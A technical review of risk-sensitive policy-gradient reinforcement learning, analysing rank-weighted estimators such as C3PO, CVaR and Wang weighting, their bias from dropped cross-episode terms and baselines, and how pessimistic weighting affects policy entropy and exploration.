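Suppose one parameter controls how boldly the agent plays, and its scores in the four episodes are 1, −1, −1 and 1, so raising it makes both the worst and the best episode more probable. The mean objective gives a gradient of (−5 + 1 − 1 + 5)/4 = 0, so the parameter does not change. The lower-of-two objective gives (−6 + 0 − 2 + 4)/4 = −1, which makes the agent less bold, and the higher-of-two objective gives +1, which makes it bolder.

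### The same estimator in Markowitz and colleagues

Markowitz and colleagues arrive at their first sampled estimator without integrating by parts. They differentiate the reshaped distribution directly and replace the derivative with respect to the return by differences between neighbouring episodes:

∇J ≈ Σ u(Rᵢ) × [ w′(i/m) ∇F(Rᵢ) − w′((i − 1)/m) ∇F(Rᵢ₋₁) ].

With u(r) = r, this is the same formula with its terms rearranged. Each ∇F(Rᵢ) appears twice in the sum, once multiplied by Rᵢ and once by −Rᵢ₊₁, both times with the slope w′(i/m). These two terms add up to −(Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) × w′(i/m) × ∇F(Rᵢ), where the sample estimate of ∇F(Rᵢ) is (S₁ + … + Sᵢ)/m. The two versions can differ only in the term for the best episode, by a constant multiple of the average score.

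Markowitz and colleagues call the estimate asymptotically consistent, meaning that it approaches the true gradient as the batch grows. They note that the ordering step assumes the returns in the batch represent the true distribution. They finally trained with a simpler method that drops the terms pairing one episode's return with another episode's score.

### Why finite batches give a biased estimate

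For the mean objective, the average of R × S over a batch is an unbiased estimate of the gradient at any batch size. The rank-based estimate is biased because, as Vijayan and Prashanth explain, the slope at an estimated rank does not, on average, equal the slope at the true rank.

The estimate is also biased because the same episodes supply both the ranks and the scores. This bias remains even when the slope is a straight line and the first cause doesn't apply. For the lower-of-two objective, the estimator in effect compares all m² ordered pairs of episodes, and the m pairs that match an episode with itself contribute nothing. The mean of the estimate is therefore exactly (1 − 1/m) ∇J. With four episodes, the average step is a quarter too short but points in the right direction, so a larger learning rate would correct it.

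With a curved slope, the direction changes too. Take w(p) = 1 − (1 − p)³, the objective for the lowest of three draws, and write J₃ for this objective and J₂ for the lower-of-two objective. The mean of the estimate is

[(m − 1)(m − 2)/m²] ∇J₃ + [3(m − 1)/(2m²)] ∇J₂.

For m = 4, this is 0.375 ∇J₃ + 0.281 ∇J₂, so the agent trains on a mixture that is less pessimistic than the designer intended. For m = 100, the two factors are 0.970 and 0.015, and the difference hardly matters.

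Small batches weaken Wang weighting in a similar way. The slope of its weight function grows without bound as the rank approaches zero, but the estimator never evaluates the slope below rank 1/m. At η = 0.5, the steepest slope it can use is about 1.7 in a batch of 10 and 2.8 in a batch of 100.

A small batch may also miss the bad outcomes. If the robot falls on 5% of its trips, about 60% of batches of ten contain no fall. All ten returns are then equal, so every gap is zero and the gradient estimate is zero for any weight function.

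### Error bound and convergence rate

Vijayan and Prashanth bound the expected squared error of the estimate by

32 M² L² B² (e² K₁² + K₂²) / m.

Here M limits the size of the return, L the number of steps in an episode, and B the length of the score vector of a single action. K₁ limits the slope of the weight function, K₂ limits how fast that slope changes, and e is about 2.718. The bound falls as 1/m, so halving the typical error takes four times as many episodes.

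The bound's rate is more informative than its constant. For the lower-of-two objective, K₁ and K₂ are both 2, and m must reach 68 before the bound falls below the largest squared gradient possible under the same assumptions. Most of the error allowed by the bound is sampling noise, since the bias here is only 1/m of the gradient.

The convergence result applies to N updates with a step size of 1/√N and batches of √N episodes. For a policy picked at random from the training run, the expected squared length of the gradient is at most a constant divided by √N. Halving this bound takes four times as many updates and eight times as many episodes in total. A small gradient only shows that the policy is near a stationary point, which may be a poor local maximum or a saddle point. The ordinary policy gradient usually has the same kind of guarantee, because the objective may have more than one peak.

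The theorem assumes finite sets of states and actions, a fixed starting state, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. The first and second derivatives of each action's log-probability and of the weight function must also be bounded. Vijayan and Prashanth infer a maximum episode length from the assumption that, under every policy, an episode has some chance of ending within a fixed number of steps, but that assumption does not imply a maximum. For example, the number of coin tosses before the first head has a finite mean but no maximum. A time limit on episodes would guarantee the maximum length that the proof needs.

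The conditions on the weight function exclude several popular choices. The slope for CVaR jumps from 1/α to 0, and the weighting functions of Tversky and Kahneman have infinite slopes at both ends. Wang weighting, which Markowitz and colleagues used in their main experiments, also violates the conditions because its slope has no upper limit. The estimator can still work in these cases, since it evaluates the slope at only a finite number of ranks in each batch, but the theorem gives no error bound or convergence rate for them.

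Vijayan and Prashanth extend the method to off-policy data by multiplying each indicator by the episode's probability ratio, which is the product of the ratios for all its actions. The estimated CDF can then exceed 1, so they cap it. The error bound grows at least as fast as the square of the largest episode ratio. In the earlier example of a hundred actions, where that ratio was about 131, the bound becomes more than 17,000 times larger.

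### The CVaR gradient

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, proposed a sampled gradient for CVaR some years before the general theorem and used it to train a risk-sensitive controller for Tetris. Like REINFORCE, their method is a likelihood-ratio method, so it multiplies the gradient of the log-likelihood by a function of the outcome.

The formula follows from the general one. For CVaR, the slope is 1/α below the α-quantile q and 0 above it, so an episode with return R below q has the coefficient −(q − R)/α, and every other episode has the coefficient 0:

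∇CVaR = E[ (R − q) × 1{R ≤ q} × S ] / α.

The quantile q also depends on θ, but its gradient does not appear. This is because CVaR can also be written as a maximum over y, reached at y = q. At a maximum, a small change in y has no first-order effect, so one can differentiate as though q were fixed.

In practice, the agent estimates q from the batch, keeps the episodes with returns below it, and multiplies each episode's score by its shortfall. Because q is estimated, this method is biased in small batches too. At α = 0.1, about nine-tenths of the episodes contribute nothing to the gradient.

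### Random perturbation

*Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2015) randomly perturbs all the policy's parameters at once instead of using scores. The agent draws a random sign for each parameter, adds a small multiple of the resulting vector to θ and runs a batch of episodes. It then subtracts the same multiple from the original θ and runs another batch. The difference between the two prospect-theory values estimates how the objective changes in that direction.

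The agent only has to estimate the value of the objective, which is easier than deriving its gradient for an awkward weight function. But scores can also be derived for prospect theory by splitting the integral at the reference return. The derivation above still works, with the slope of w⁻ at F(r) for returns below the reference and the slope of w⁺ at 1 − F(r) for returns above it, each multiplied by the slope of the utility function. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) develops a policy gradient theorem and a sampling-based algorithm for these objectives.

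Vijayan and Prashanth (2022), in *A policy gradient approach for optimization of smooth risk measures*, turn perturbation into a template for any objective whose gradient changes smoothly with θ. The agent draws n random directions v of length 1, runs m episodes with θ + μv and another m with θ − μv for each of them, and averages

d × [ρ(θ + μv) − ρ(θ − μv)] / (2μ) × v,

where ρ is the estimated value of the objective, d the number of parameters and μ the size of the perturbation. For a distortion risk measure, ρ is the weighted sum of ordered returns that gave the batch of four a value of 3.

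The template also reaches a rate of 1/√N, but it needs many more episodes. Each update uses 2mn episodes, and m and n are both √N in the theorem. A run of 10,000 updates therefore needs 20,000 episodes per update, compared with 100 for the order-statistic method. The bound also grows with d², which is 100 million for a network of 10,000 parameters. An off-policy variant avoids the extra episodes by reusing one batch for all the perturbed policies, but it introduces probability ratios.

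Vijayan and Prashanth justify the template partly by the objective of mean minus a multiple of variance. They consider the likelihood-ratio method impractical for this objective because the gradient of E[R²] involves the gradient of the value function at every state. Their argument applies to a step-by-step formula. For whole episodes, the gradient of E[R²] is E[R² × S], and Tamar and colleagues cite a likelihood-ratio estimator for mean and variance from 2012. The template is more useful when no such formula is available. Its smoothness condition excludes CVaR and prospect theory, which Vijayan and Prashanth leave for future work, perhaps with smoothed weight functions.

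### Exponential utility

The exponential utility avoids ranks altogether. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, study the objective

J = (1/β) log E[e^(βR)],

which is pessimistic for negative β and close to the mean plus β/2 times the variance when β is small. Up to a positive factor, its gradient is E[e^(βR) × S]/β. A plain average over episodes estimates this without bias because the coefficient of an episode depends only on its own return.

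The exponential causes difficulty because the weights it gives episodes depend on the scale of their returns. In the batch of 0, 4, 6 and 10, the worst episode gets 98% of the total weight with β = −1 and 39% with β = −0.1. Dividing the returns by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10, so the effect of a given β depends on the units of the return. Under the lower-of-two objective, the worst of four episodes gets 43.75% of the weight in any units. With large returns, the exponential can also fall outside the range of ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds e^(−1000) to zero.

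Granados and Pacheco derive gradient theorems that use individual steps instead of the exponential of a full return. Their critic learns the logarithm of the expected exponentiated return, and they normalise and clip its gradient. On CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task, they trained critics with β set to −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1. Their critic led to an optimal policy for all four values, while a critic that represented the exponential directly did so for one.

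They then tested the full off-policy algorithm on three simulated robots, with ten random seeds each. Part of each robot's track added zero-mean noise to the reward, so only a risk-averse agent had a reason to avoid it. The trained agents spent little time there and earned average returns comparable to those of other risk-averse methods. The agents also outperformed an earlier exponential actor-critic on all three tasks. The off-policy gradient omits a term that is hard to estimate, and the proof that each step still improves the policy covers only tabular policies. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that β needs tuning and that the updates may still be unstable in some settings.

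### Newton methods

The methods described so far use only the gradient of the objective. Pachal and colleagues also estimate its curvature, by differentiating the CDF formula a second time. Each update maximises a quadratic approximation of the objective minus a penalty proportional to the cube of the step length. The curvature helps the agent leave saddle points, where the gradient is zero but moving in some direction would still increase the objective. However, the theory requires bounds on three derivatives of the weight function.

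The Newton method needs on the order of ε^(−3.5) episodes to bring the expected length of the gradient down to order ε. The guarantee for the order-statistic method requires on the order of ε^(−6) episodes to reach the same target. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of episodes by about 11 for the Newton method and by 64 for the order-statistic method. Pachal and colleagues list the order-statistic method at ε^(−2), but that figure counts updates instead of episodes and refers to the squared length of the gradient, so it isn't directly comparable.

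Using curvature improved the mean return only slightly when Pachal and colleagues maximised Gini deviation on the grid with the cliff. Averaged over ten runs, the return was −13.6 with the Newton method and −14.1 with the gradient alone. Both algorithms followed Markowitz and colleagues in dropping the terms between different episodes from the gradient estimate, so these experiments do not test the exact estimate.

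## Does the simplified estimator used in practice still follow the stated objective?

The simplified estimator does not generally follow the stated objective. The objective's gradient has two terms, and the algorithm Markowitz and colleagues use in practice keeps only one. The size of the error depends on the baseline and on why returns vary between episodes. A bad baseline can lead the agent to prefer worse outcomes, but the error can be small if the critic is good and most of the variation comes from the starting layout.

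### From the full estimate to C3PO

The full estimate multiplies each episode's return by the scores of other episodes as well as by its own. Markowitz and colleagues drop every product of one episode's return and another episode's score, on the grounds that these products average zero. This leaves

∇J ≈ (1/N) Σ u(Rᵢ) × [ w′(i/N) + w′((i − 1)/N) ] × Sᵢ,

where N is the number of episodes in the batch and i is an episode's rank, counted from the worst. The bracket is the rank weight. With w(p) = p, it equals 2 for every episode, which would double the ordinary policy gradient, so Markowitz and colleagues add that the weights should be normalised over each batch. In the batch of 0, 4, 6 and 10 with w(p) = 1 − (1 − p)², the rank weights are 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. Dividing by their average gives 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25.

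The next step subtracts a constant baseline, such as the batch mean, from each return. Markowitz and colleagues then replace the whole return with the utility still to come, replace the constant baseline with a critic, and add generalised advantage estimation and a form of clipping. The clipping differs slightly from PPO's, which affects exploration in its own right.

In the final version, the rank weight multiplies the advantage of every action in the episode. The sign of the advantage determines whether an action becomes more or less probable, and the episode's rank affects only the size of that change.

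The algorithm is called C3PO, short for Cumulative Prospect Proximal Policy Optimization. Each round of training has six steps:

1. The agent runs a batch of complete episodes with its current policy.
2. For every step, it adds up the discounted utility from there to the end of the episode.
3. It fits the critic to these sums by least squares.
4. It uses the updated critic to estimate the advantage of every action.
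5. It sorts the episodes by total return and computes their rank weights.
6. It takes several clipped gradient steps on the weighted advantages, and stops early if the new policy has moved too far from the old one.

C3PO needs complete episodes because it ranks them by total return, whereas standard PPO can learn from unfinished episodes because its critic estimates the missing rewards. In the experiments, each batch held 30 episodes of 1,000 steps. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that partial episodes would work where they have meaningful outcomes of their own, as they often do in Atari games.

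C3PO trained 13% slower than PPO on average, which Markowitz and colleagues attribute to sorting the returns. But sorting 30 numbers takes almost no time compared with training a neural network, so most of the slowdown probably has another cause.

As written, the formula also fails for the worst episode under pessimistic Wang weighting, because w′(0) is infinite. Markowitz and colleagues set the term containing w′(0) to zero in their full estimate. If the code does the same with the rank weights, the worst of 30 episodes gets only about half the weight of the second worst at η = 0.5.

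Markowitz and colleagues tested the later refinements on their prospect-theory objective and found that these made learning considerably more sample-efficient. The simplest version they tested already used rank weights with the batch mean as baseline, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of dropping the cross-episode terms.

### Problems in the proofs

Four lemmas in the appendix support these steps. In Lemma 0.1, Markowitz and colleagues consider two independent episodes, i and j, and show that the average of u(Rᵢ) × Sⱼ is zero, because the average score is zero whatever happened in the other episode. This is correct for two episodes picked at random. In the estimate, however, i and j are ranks, and the formula treats the scores of episodes below rank i differently from those above it. Knowing that an episode ended at or below r changes its average score:

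E[ S | R ≤ r ] = ∇F(r) / F(r).

This follows from the expression for ∇F(r) that begins Markowitz and colleagues' own derivation. This gradient is zero only if a small change in θ leaves the probability of a return at or below r unchanged.

For example, in the earlier choice between left (probability 0.8, score 0.2, return 101) and right (score −0.8, return 100), the score averages zero over all episodes but is −0.8 in every episode with a return of 100 or less.

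Dropping the cross-episode terms can also increase the variance of the estimate, which Lemma 0.2 claims it reduces. Suppose every episode returns 100 and the objective is the lower of two draws. The full estimate is then zero in every batch. Without the cross-episode terms, the estimate is 100 times a weighted average of the scores, which varies from batch to batch.

The dropped terms partly served as a baseline. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* similarly observes that when w(p) = p, the order-statistic formula of Vijayan and Prashanth reduces to an ordinary score estimate with one end of the return range as its baseline.

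Markowitz and colleagues argue in Lemmas 0.3 and 0.4 that constant and state-dependent baselines introduce no bias. Both proofs move the rank weight outside the average over actions, on the grounds that it doesn't depend on the state or action. But an episode's rank depends on its return, which depends on the actions.

The choice between left and right again gives a simple test. Under the lower-of-two objective, right episodes occupy the bottom fifth of the ranks and have an average weight of 1.8, while left episodes have an average weight of 0.8. In a large batch, the simplified gradient with baseline b is

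0.2 × 1.8 × (100 − b) × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.8 × (101 − b) × 0.2 = −15.872 + 0.16b.

Without a baseline, the gradient is about −15.9, so the agent learns to choose "right", which is always worse. With a baseline of 100, the gradient is 0.128. With the mean return of 100.8 as the baseline, it is 0.256, which happens to be the exact value.

Replacing whole returns with the utility still to come has the same difficulty. Leaving out earlier rewards is harmless only because their product with the action's score averages to zero. This no longer holds if the product also includes a rank weight that the action can change.

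### The missing term

The error can be written down exactly. The following split is not in the published papers discussed here, but it needs only the product rule. For a continuous distribution of returns with density f, the objective is the integral of u(r) w′(F(r)) f(r). A change of θ alters both f and F, so

∇J = E[ u(R) w′(F(R)) S ] + ∫ u(r) w″(F(r)) f(r) ∇F(r) dr,

where w″ is the rate at which the slope of w changes. The first term covers the change in how often each return occurs, with the weight of that return held fixed. The second covers the change in the weights themselves as returns move up or down the ranking.

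After normalisation, the simplified estimate approaches the first term alone. The second comes from the cross-episode terms. When one estimates ∇F from the lower-ranked episodes throughout, those terms are

Σ u(Rᵢ) × [ w′(i/N) − w′((i − 1)/N) ] × (S₁ + … + Sᵢ₋₁) / N.

Each bracket is about w″/N, but the sum has N terms, so it does not shrink as the batch grows, unlike the error that Vijayan and Prashanth bounded. For the mean objective, w″ is zero, so the simplified estimator leaves nothing out.

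The proceedings entry for Markowitz and colleagues lists no correction. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* compares the two methods and attributes their different estimators to where each applies the utility function. In its objective, the utility transforms the returns before the weighting, whereas Markowitz and colleagues rank the raw returns. This can't be the whole explanation, because the estimators still differ when u(r) = r, where the utility leaves the returns unchanged. The paper does not discuss the dropped terms.

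The paper's own theorem provides a way to avoid the problem. The agent can compute an exact coefficient for each episode and use it in place of the return in REINFORCE. For u(r) = r and a single weight function, this coefficient is C(R) up to a constant. Computing it adds only a sort, so the simplified estimator saves little computation.

The simplification is useful because it provides advantages for individual steps, while C(R) applies to the episode as a whole. An agent could receive C(R) as a single reward at the end of the episode and use a critic in the ordinary way, but it would lose the guidance of rewards at earlier steps.

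### Why the baseline matters

With a baseline b, the missing term becomes

∫ (u(r) − b) w″(F(r)) f(r) ∇F(r) dr.

Because the exact gradient does not depend on b, the simplified gradient must depend on it. The simplified gradient's error tends to be small when b is near the returns where the slope of w changes most. The table shows the centred coefficients for the batch of four under the lower-of-two objective.

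| Return | Exact | Simplified, no baseline | Simplified, mean as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −3 | −6.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 4 | −0.5 | 3.25 |

For the last column, the returns minus their mean of 5 are −5, −1, 1 and 5. Multiplying by the normalised rank weights gives −8.75, −1.25, 0.75 and 1.25, and subtracting their average of −2 gives the entries shown. These entries are fairly close to the exact coefficients and in the same order. Without the mean return as a baseline, the best episode has a negative coefficient and the agent learns to prefer a return of 4.

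Adding 10 to every return makes this worse. The exact coefficients stay the same, but the simplified coefficients without a baseline become 4.5, 4.5, −1 and −8. The agent then learns to avoid its best episodes, although a constant bonus should not change what it learns.

CVaR is the extreme case, because the slope of its weight function changes only at rank α. The missing term therefore comes only from the α-quantile q. It is proportional to (q − b) × ∇F(q), so it vanishes for every parameter only if the baseline b equals q. With α = 0.5 in the batch of four, q is 4. Setting b = 4 gives weighted coefficients of −8, 0, 0 and 0, so training discourages the worst episode. Without a baseline, the coefficients are 0, 8, 0 and 0, so training makes a return of 4 more likely and returns of 6 and 10 less likely.

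Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, derive the same condition from the requirement that the worst fraction of episodes always has total probability α. They credit Tamar and colleagues with showing that any other baseline biases the CVaR gradient, sometimes enough to reverse its direction. Greenberg and colleagues add that many CVaR methods therefore use plain REINFORCE without a critic, while others accept the bias because a critic reduces the noise.

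### Wang weighting with normal returns

Wang weighting spreads its emphasis over all ranks, so no single quantile is the right baseline. Suppose returns are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let z = (R − μ)/σ. With the mean as baseline, the simplified coefficient is

σ × z × exp(−ηz − η²/2).

For positive η, the simplified coefficient rises until z = 1/η and then falls. At η = 0.5, an episode two standard deviations above the mean gets the most reinforcement, and better episodes get less. The exact coefficient keeps rising, but more and more slowly. The table gives centred coefficients at η = 0.5, in units of σ.

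| Standard deviations from the mean | Mean objective | Wang, exact | Wang, simplified with mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −2.80 | −4.30 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.91 | −0.95 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.35 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.61 | 1.09 |

Few episodes in a batch of 30 lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, so the peak itself should matter little. The heavy penalty on bad episodes matters more. If returns stay normal as the policy changes, the Wang objective is μ − ησ and its exact gradient is ∇μ − η∇σ. Averaging the simplified coefficient times the score gives

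(1 + η²) ∇μ − η(2 + η²) ∇σ.

At η = 0.5, this is 1.25∇μ − 1.125∇σ, which has the same direction as the gradient of μ − 0.9σ. The agent would therefore give up 0.9 units of mean return for each unit of standard deviation removed, instead of the intended 0.5. Likewise, the optimistic setting, η = −0.5, rewards spread at a rate of 0.9 instead of 0.5.

This may help to explain an odd result in PointGoal2, one of the Safety Gym tasks. The agents that Markowitz and colleagues trained on the optimistic objective reached an optimistic Wang value of 14.0, while agents trained on the mean reached 18.5. But poor exploration under the optimistic weighting could also produce this result, so it does not isolate the estimator's effect.

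### Emphasis on hard layouts

Treating rank weights as independent of actions would be correct in Safety Gym if the weight depended only on how the layout's average return ranks among all layouts. The agent has no influence over which random layout it gets, so its actions in an episode would not affect that episode's weight, and any baseline would be harmless.

The ranking of layouts would still change as the policy improved, but this would not affect the gradient, because a small policy change can only swap layouts whose average returns are almost equal, and swapping the weights of two equal values leaves the objective unchanged. Training would therefore follow the exact gradient of an objective that gives hard layouts more weight.

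Greenberg and colleagues prove this for CVaR in meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to new ones. They run several trials on each task, average the returns, and train only on the tasks with the lowest averages, using all the trials on those tasks, including the successful ones. Training therefore reinforces whatever worked on a hard task, whereas ordinary CVaR training only discourages what went badly.

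C3PO ranks single episodes, so a low rank can result from either a hard layout or bad luck on an easy one. A good critic helps separate the two. It predicts a low return on a hard layout, so an agent that does better than predicted there has a positive advantage. If the episode still ranks near the bottom, its rank weight is large, and the update strongly reinforces the actions that helped.

The normal case shows how well this works. Let σ_L be the spread of the layouts' average returns and σ_W the spread of returns within a layout, both normal, with σ² = σ_L² + σ_W². The exact gradient is then

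∇μ − η(σ_L/σ) ∇σ_L − η(σ_W/σ) ∇σ_W.

Suppose the baseline is a critic's prediction at the start of the episode, and it equals the layout's true average. Apart from a common factor, the simplified estimator then gets the first two terms right and roughly doubles the third. With η = 0.5 and layouts responsible for 90% of the variance, it correctly penalises differences between layouts at a rate of 0.47, but it penalises the spread within layouts at 0.31 instead of 0.16.

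With the batch mean as baseline, the agent behaves as if η were 0.9 even when layouts cause nearly all the spread. The hard-layout interpretation therefore depends on both the critic and the environment. A critic that can see only part of the layout would probably fall between these two cases. Markowitz and colleagues do not report how much of the spread in Safety Gym comes from the layout. Running several episodes on each of a fixed set of layouts would be enough to measure this.

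Markowitz and colleagues also ran a pilot on MT10, a robot-manipulation benchmark with ten families of tasks and 50 variants of each. They ranked episodes from all the tasks together by total reward and used η = 0.75. With three random seeds, C3PO did markedly better than standard multi-task PPO, as one would expect if the weights direct training towards hard tasks. But the rewards were not on a common scale, so a task could also rank as hard simply because its rewards were smaller.

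## Why might weighting bad episodes more heavily keep a policy exploring?

Markowitz and colleagues base their explanation on the form of their update. Low-return episodes should contain more actions with negative advantages, so giving these episodes more weight strengthens the updates that make bad actions less likely. Those updates let probability spread over the other actions, so the policy should keep more entropy and be less likely to settle early on mediocre behaviour. Optimistic weighting should have the opposite effect, because it strengthens the updates that concentrate probability on good actions.

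Their example is the Gaussian policy that they used in Safety Gym. A network outputs the mean action μ for each control dimension, while the standard deviation σ is a separate parameter with the same value in every state. Let z = (a − μ)/σ be the distance of an action from the mean in standard deviations. One action with advantage A then contributes

(1/σ) × (z² − 1) × A

to the gradient for σ. The middle factor is negative whenever the action lies within one standard deviation of the mean, which happens about 68% of the time. As an agent learns, actions near the mean tend to have higher advantages, so σ usually shrinks. If the weighting emphasises negative advantages, that 68% of actions will often contribute a negative times a negative, which pushes σ up. Markowitz and colleagues conclude that the shrinking may slow down or even reverse.

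### A common shift cancels

This argument accounts for the sign of each push on σ but not its size. The factor z² − 1 averages about −0.71 over the central 68% of actions and about +1.53 over the other 32%. Weighted by frequency, these cancel, so the factor averages zero over all actions. Lowering every advantage by the same amount therefore leaves the average push on σ unchanged.

The average push is therefore a covariance:

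(1/σ) × Cov(z², A).

Rank weighting replaces the advantage A with W × A, where W is the normalised rank weight. This can keep σ large only if it changes how actions far from the mean compare with actions close to it. Making the weighted advantages more negative overall isn't enough.

Low-return episodes need not contain mostly negative advantages either, since an agent can do better than the critic predicted on a hard layout.

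### Where the bad episodes come from

Two small cases, each with one action per episode, show how the covariance behaves. In the first, the return is −z², so the mean action is best. In the second, the return is z, so it rises steadily in one direction. The table gives the average push on log σ in a large batch, using the simplified estimator with the mean return as baseline.

| Objective | Return −z² | Return z |
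|---|---|---|
| Lower of two (pessimistic) | −3.27 | −0.85 |
| Mean | −2.00 | 0 |
| Higher of two (optimistic) | −0.73 | +0.85 |

Pessimism narrows the policy faster in both cases, the opposite of what Markowitz and colleagues expect. The exact gradients have the same signs. The agent's own random choices cause all the variation in returns here, and a pessimistic objective penalises that variation. In the first case, the worst episodes come from the most unusual actions, so weighting those episodes more heavily discourages unusual actions.

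The result can reverse when differences between layouts cause the variation in returns. Suppose half the layouts are easy and the mean action is the right one, with advantages of 1 − z². On the other half, an obstacle is straight ahead and swerving either way helps, with advantages of ½(z² − 1). The easy layouts push log σ by −2 and the hard ones by +1, so the average push is −0.5 with equal weights. If the hard layouts fill the bottom half of the ranking, the lower-of-two objective gives them an average weight of 1.5 and the easy ones 0.5. The average push becomes +0.25, and the policy widens.

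The argument therefore holds when bad episodes come from situations where the policy's usual action is wrong, but not when they come from unusual actions in situations the policy already handles well.

The favourable case is plausible in Safety Gym because its layouts are random. Markowitz and colleagues compared four objectives in three environments and found higher policy variance with pessimistic weighting. In a separate test on PointButton2, the policy widened as η increased. They don't report the covariance between z² and the weighted advantage, which would show whether the widening came from the hard layouts.

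The measured width also overstates how varied the robot's movements are. Controls have limits, and an action drawn beyond a limit has the same effect as one at the limit. If the mean lies on a limit, half of all draws produce the same movement, however large σ is. Markowitz and colleagues therefore also computed an entropy that takes the limits into account. They describe it as typically higher under pessimistic weighting, but in the tests of different η it could be higher or lower.

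### The covariance formula for entropy

The same rule applies to policies that choose among discrete options, such as a language model choosing its next word. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, state it for a policy with an independent adjustable score, or logit, for every possible output. They assume a natural-gradient step, which rescales the ordinary gradient to account for how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities. With step size κ, such a step adds κA to the logit of each output. The log-probability of an output then changes by κ(A − E[A]), and to first order the entropy H changes by

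ΔH ≈ −κ × Cov(log π, A).

Entropy falls when likely outputs have high advantages and rises when unlikely ones do. Reducing the probability of a bad output raises entropy if the output was likely, but lowers it if the output was already rare. The Gaussian result is a special case of the same formula, because the log-probability of a Gaussian action is −z²/2 plus a term that does not depend on the action.

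Two papers use versions of the formula in which adding the same constant to every advantage affects the change in entropy. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adds a term equal to the average advantage times the entropy. By that formula, advantages that are negative on average would lower entropy, contrary to the pessimistic argument. But the extra term can't be right when the advantage is constant, because the policy-gradient update in the paper's theorem is then zero and entropy doesn't change.

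*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a higher baseline raises entropy. It bases this on a one-step formula that uses the covariance of log π with π × (r − b), where r is the reward and b the baseline. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives this kind of formula by assuming that the advantages in each state average zero, but r − b generally does not. Subtracting the average removes b from the formula. Yet changing the baseline did change the course of entropy in Wu and colleagues' experiments, so the effect probably comes from something outside the one-step formula.

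Tests of the formula have given mixed results. *ENVS* (2026) cites work by Cui and colleagues in which the covariance stayed positive throughout training under four algorithms, including PPO, as the formula requires if entropy keeps falling. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the covariance with the measured change in entropy at each step and found only weak rank correlations. The paper suggests that the optimisers used in practice differ from the plain gradient steps in the theory.

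*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) avoids this problem by replacing the advantage in the formula with the actual rate of change of each output's log-probability. The formula is then exact for continuous updates, but using it requires knowing how the whole network responds to an update.

### When risk-averse updates weaken the covariance

Ren and colleagues also prove that a risk-averse objective can weaken the covariance. Their objective, Mixed Value-at-Risk, gives extra weight to the worst fraction α of results, ordinary weight to those between ranks α and β, and none to those above β. With their usual settings, the weights before normalisation are 1.5 for the worst fifth, 1 for the middle three-fifths and 0 for the best fifth.

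The proof uses the exact coefficient C(R) in place of the advantage. The covariance can then be written as

Cov(log π, C(R)) = ∫ w′(F(t)) × k(t) dt, where k(t) = Cov(log π, 1{R > t}).

The mean objective has slope w′ = 1 everywhere. If k is negative for low returns and positive for high ones, weighting low returns more strengthens the negative contribution to the covariance, and weighting high returns less weakens the positive contribution. Both changes lower the covariance, so the entropy falls less or rises more.

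To get this pattern, Ren and colleagues assume that the policy is at least as confident as average both when it succeeds and when it fails badly. Above rank β, average log-probability must not fall as returns rise. Below rank α, it must not increase with returns. At both boundaries, it must be at least the overall average.

The lower half of this assumption determines the result. For example, suppose two policies for answering a question both have a 0.2 probability of giving a bad answer, with a return of 0, a 0.6 probability of a middling answer, with a return of 1, and a 0.2 probability of a good answer, with a return of 2. The first policy gives one bad answer and one good answer with probability 0.2 each, and 60 middling answers with probability 0.01 each. The second gives 20 bad answers with probability 0.01 each, and three middling answers and one good answer with probability 0.2 each.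 Positive entries in the table mean that entropy falls.

| Covariance of log-probability and coefficient | Lower of two | Mean | Higher of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One confident mistake | −0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Scattered mistakes | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Pessimism raises the first policy's entropy, but it lowers the second policy's entropy faster than the mean objective does. When the robot's mean action is best, its policy resembles the second one, because its least probable actions produce its worst results.

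Ren and colleagues checked their assumption on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to each training question, averaged the rewards, and found that log-probability fell as reward increased over the lowest 30% of the range and rose over the highest 30%. The pattern was similar on three of four test sets (Minerva, Olympiad and AMC), although log-probability fluctuated in the middle of the range on AMC. On the fourth, the easier MATH set, the pattern was weak at the lower end.

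This check doesn't match the theorem well. The theorem compares different answers to the same question, but the check compares average confidence across questions of different difficulty. A model can be confidently wrong on hard questions without its wrong answers being more probable than its right ones on any given question. The check also divides each answer's log-probability by its length, which the theorem does not do. Finally, the check measures the model before training, but the assumption would have to hold at every training step for entropy to stay higher throughout.

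Ren and colleagues trained one model on the risk-averse objective and another on a risk-seeking counterpart. Entropy fell early and then stayed near 0.2 with the risk-averse objective, but dropped sharply with the risk-seeking one. This agrees with the theorem, but the result might also be partly due to the risk-averse objective's advantages never being positive, since the best answers get zero and all others get less. This makes no difference under the one-step formula, but it could still have an effect here because the training took several clipped steps on each batch.

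### Repeated steps, clipping and small batches

In PPO, a shift common to all actions still cancels after the first step, as long as no action reaches the clipping limit. PPO multiplies each action's gradient by the probability ratio ρ, which turns an average over the old policy into one over the new policy, and the new policy's score also averages to zero.

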